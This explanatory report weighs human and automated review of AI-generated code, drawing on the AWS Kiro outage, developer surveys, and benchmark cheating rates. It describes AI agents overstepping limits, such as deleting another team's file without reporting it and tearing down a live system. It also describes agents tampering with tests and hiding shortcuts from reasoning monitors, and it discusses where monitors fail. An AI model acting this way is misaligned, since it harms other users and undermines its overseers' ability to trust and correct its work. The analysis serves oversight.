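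The other incident happened in December 2025 at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud division. In *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, Quinn (2026) describes how Kiro, Amazon's AI coding assistant, tore down and replaced part of a live system. This interrupted Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, in mainland China. According to GeekWire, the *Financial Times* blamed Amazon's AI tools for at least two AWS outages. Amazon replied that the second never happened and that the first was "user error", specifically misconfigured access controls (quoted in Slashdot's *Amazon Disputes Report an AWS Service Was Taken Down*).

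Amazon has explained why Kiro was able to do this, but not why it did. Quinn, a persistent critic of the company, argues that Amazon blames its engineers to protect its AI products. But his account does not establish whether Kiro chose the teardown or an engineer asked for it, so the outage is not a proven AI error.

A code review might also have missed the danger. The instructions for building the replacement could have been correct, because the harm came from running them on a system that customers were using. A person or a monitoring model that saw the planned teardown beforehand could have stopped it, provided Kiro had to wait for an answer. Stricter permissions would have blocked the teardown without any review.

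Quinn says the proposed remedy was mandatory peer review of AI-generated changes to live systems, and objects that Amazon had been laying off the people who would have to do it. Amazon cut about 30,000 corporate jobs between October 2025 and January 2026. But many of the October cuts were to middle managers, so the total doesn't measure how many qualified reviewers the company lost. For this kind of incident, it matters more that reviewers check the commands an agent runs as well as the code it submits.

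### What the surveys asked

Reports that developers release code without reading it mostly rely on surveys, and nearly all of these were paid for by companies that sell tools for checking code. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored LeadDev's survey. Sonar, which sells code verification, ran one in October 2025. Sauce Labs (2026), which sells software testing, surveyed executives and engineering leaders. The research firm Coleman Parkes carried out another for Undo, which sells debugging tools. That survey found that the main bottleneck had moved from writing code to debugging, understanding and maintaining it (InfoQ, *Survey Finds AI-Generated Code Increases Debugging and Failure Rates*, 2026).

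| Survey | Sponsor | Respondents | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeadDev, 2026 | CodeRabbit | 377 engineers and leaders, of whom 325 finished | 26% are very confident that they understand AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones |
| Sonar, 2025 | Sonar | More than 1,100 developers | 48% always check AI-generated code before committing it |
| Sauce Labs, 2026 | Sauce Labs | 400 American executives and engineering leaders | 83% of organisations run live software that is more than 10% AI-generated |

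These percentages don't measure how much code ships unread. Sonar's 48% is the easiest to misread. LeadDev's *You can’t verify all the AI-generated code* (2026) gives the wording as "always check", while ITPro reports that fewer than half of developers review the code before committing it. Developers who don't always check could include some who check 19 of every 20 generated changes and some who check none. Committing a change only saves it to a project's history, and a colleague may still review it before it goes live.

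The same survey found that 96% of developers don't fully trust AI-generated code to work correctly. A careful developer wouldn't fully trust a colleague's code without testing it either, so the result would mean more if Sonar had asked the same question about human-written code.

LeadDev's 26% at least includes a comparison with human-written code, but it counts only people who are "very confident", not those who are fairly confident. Many of the 47% whose organisations rely on agents to review their own code may also have a person review it. *Nearly all software teams admit to shipping AI-generated code* (Cawley, 2026) covers a study which concluded that verification had not kept pace. A team can ship generated code after reading every line, so the "nearly all" in that title is evidence that generated code is common, but it doesn't measure how often people skip review.

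The sponsors all benefit if customers worry about checking, so the questions and the publicity call for caution. Sonar also recruited partly from its own user community, whose members may care more about code quality than most developers. But developers may not like to admit in a survey that they skip checks, so the true share who always check could be below 48%.

The surveys are more useful as evidence that reviewers have more to read. Sonar's respondents estimated that 42% of the code they commit is AI-generated or AI-assisted, and expected this to reach 65% by 2027. In LeadDev's survey, half of respondents said that pull requests per developer had risen by at least 25% since they adopted AI coding tools. If reviewers spend the same total time on 25% more pull requests, each one gets 20% less time. Kerner reports that pull requests are also getting bigger, which leaves even less time per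 line. In the same survey, 45% of respondents named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software.

### Watching agents while they work

A company can also have a model read an agent's reasoning while the agent works. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports that such monitoring has exposed agents that subverted tests, deceived users or gave up on hard problems. A reviewer who sees only the finished code might miss this behaviour.

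An alert is only worth a person's time if it is right often enough, which depends heavily on how often the agent misbehaves. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, gives some idea of how much that rate varies. One of its tests covers 20 models and measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The scenarios use 11 environments, and Gray Swan repeats each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*).

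Cheating includes tampering with a task's scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one example, a user asked an agent to free up space in a storage area that several teams shared. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and did not report the deletion. An automatic check of the free space would have passed. A person reading the agent's commands would have seen the deletion, but would have had to know or look up that somebody needed the file.

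OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, gives rates of 50.9% for SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. OpenAI and Anthropic models had the seven lowest rates.

The next table applies the same imaginary monitor to five of these models. The monitor flags 80% of runs in which an agent cheats and 5% of runs in which it doesn't. Only the cheating rates come from Gray Swan's tests.

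| Model | Runs with cheating, per 1,000 | Alerts | Share of alerts that are right | Cheating runs missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 8 | 56 | 11% | 2 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 41 | 81 | 41% | 8 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 80 | 110 | 58% | 16 |
| Grok 4.7 | 509 | 432 | 94% | 102 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 628 | 521 | 96% | 126 |

A single review rule would therefore work badly across these models. If people read only the runs that the monitor flags, they miss 2 cheating runs in 1,000 with Astra but 126 with Gemini 3.8 Flash. If they read every run, they find cheating in more than half of Flash's runs, but have to read about 125 of Astra's for each one that cheats. Few people would stay attentive through that many clean runs. Astra's flagged runs could also wear them down, since about nine in ten would be false alarms.

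A rule for each company's models wouldn't solve this either, because models from the same company can cheat at very different rates. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs, Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. A team that switches to a cheaper model from the same company may need to change how it reviews the work. The team would be sensible to check a sample of runs on its own tasks first, because these may offer more or fewer chances to cheat than Gray Swan's scenarios.

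The real alert figures would also differ from those in the table. Monitors read some models' reasoning more successfully than others', and in Google's accidental training run the model learned to leave many of its shortcuts out of the text. It is also hard to measure how much cheating a monitor misses. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, points out that people usually detect cheating by inspecting the work or asking a model to judge it, and that both can be unreliable. Efroni builds known opportunities to cheat into coding tasks, so that a program can automatically detect when an agent uses one. A company could test its own monitor the same way, though it would learn nothing about kinds of cheating it hadn't thought to plant.

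A low cheating rate also doesn't guarantee good code. An agent that doesn't cheat can still introduce a bug that makes the payment service charge people twice. Whether a person reviews a change should still depend on its stakes, and the cheating rate can help organisations decide how closely to watch the agent on everything else.

Cheating on minor tasks may be a warning about major ones. The title of Cawley (2026), *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, quotes this argument. There is some evidence for it. According to InternetUA, Anthropic found in August 2026 that models which learned to cheat during training later developed more serious kinds of misbehaviour. Good behaviour on minor tasks is much weaker evidence of good behaviour on major ones, because a model that behaves well when it tidies a storage area may face different pressures when it works on a payment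 system. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports some cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations and warns that cheating could do harm in deployment, particularly where the stakes are high.

### Leaving the code unread

Some programmers have deliberately stopped reading generated code. Seemann (2026), in *Releasing AI-generated software*, quotes a July 2026 post by Robert C. Martin, author of *Clean Code*, a well-known book on programming style. Martin's strategy was to "not read any of the code written by my agents", because he would lose the productivity they offer if he did. He surrounded the agents with tests, quality measures and other constraints, and reported very high confidence in the results. Seemann notes that Martin has since retreated from this use of constraints, so the post is weak evidence of a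 settled practice.

One of Martin's constraints, mutation testing, checks the tests themselves. A tool makes small changes to the program, such as replacing "and" with "or", and runs the tests again. If they all still pass, the tests weren't checking that part of the program. In the payment service, for example, the tool might change the line that creates a new reference number for each attempt. If no test fails, the team knows that its tests don't check reference numbers.

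But an agent could respond with a test that confirms each attempt gets a new number. The tool would then report that the line is covered, although the test would fail if someone fixed the fault. To prevent this, someone who knows that both attempts should share a number has to read the test or write down the rule, but they don't need to read the code.

Seemann first asked how anyone could know that unread code was correct, then conceded that reading code never proved it correct either. Some research suggests that code review is one of the better ways to find bugs, but reviewers still miss some. He compares the problem to self-driving cars, which only have to be better than human drivers. He sees no inherent barrier to a process run entirely by language models, but he doesn't claim that anyone has achieved one that meets this standard.

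The standard is reasonable but hard to apply without counting the faults that reach users under each method on similar changes, and Martin's confidence is no substitute for that count. The best review agent in the open-source tests missed about a fifth of the bugs that human reviewers had caught, so a team that drops human review should expect to miss some bugs that reviewers would have found, unless its tests catch them.

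Tests are also weakest against an agent that tampers with them or finds a way to pass without doing the job. Extra tests may give such an agent more to work around. Martin's approach is therefore much safer with a model that cheats in 0.8% of runs than with one that cheats in 62.8%. Keeping some tests where the agent can't read or change them would help with either model.

Harjot Gill, the chief executive of CodeRabbit, gives another reason for review. Kerner reports his argument that product managers used to filter out weak ideas because engineers' time was expensive, but now anyone can turn an idea into code, so "review is the only gate left". Gill sells AI reviews, and his argument supports checking changes but not necessarily having people read them. A person may still be the better judge of whether a change is worth making, and can often decide that from a description.

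Seemann's larger concern is who is responsible for the faults that remain. He distinguishes benign errors, which people can correct, from serious ones, such as one that delivers a fatal dose of radiation. One of his benign examples is a message that arrives twice, but that error would be serious if the message told a bank to take a payment.

If a serious error leads to a court case, Seemann expects the court to look for a person to hold responsible. He imagines a judge telling a programmer that whoever signed off on the release can go to prison, since an AI can't. This is a prediction, and a court might hold the company liable instead. It still points to a problem with approval rules that don't require reading the code, because the person who signs becomes responsible for faults they had little chance of finding.

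Seemann thinks people will take the risk anyway. He compares them to drivers in Denmark, where the traffic authority provisionally approved Tesla's supervised self-driving system in June 2026 on the condition that the driver stays responsible and attentive. A driver who is watching the road can still brake, but someone who has approved a release without reading the code has to rely on the tests to reveal the fault and on being able to undo the release in time.
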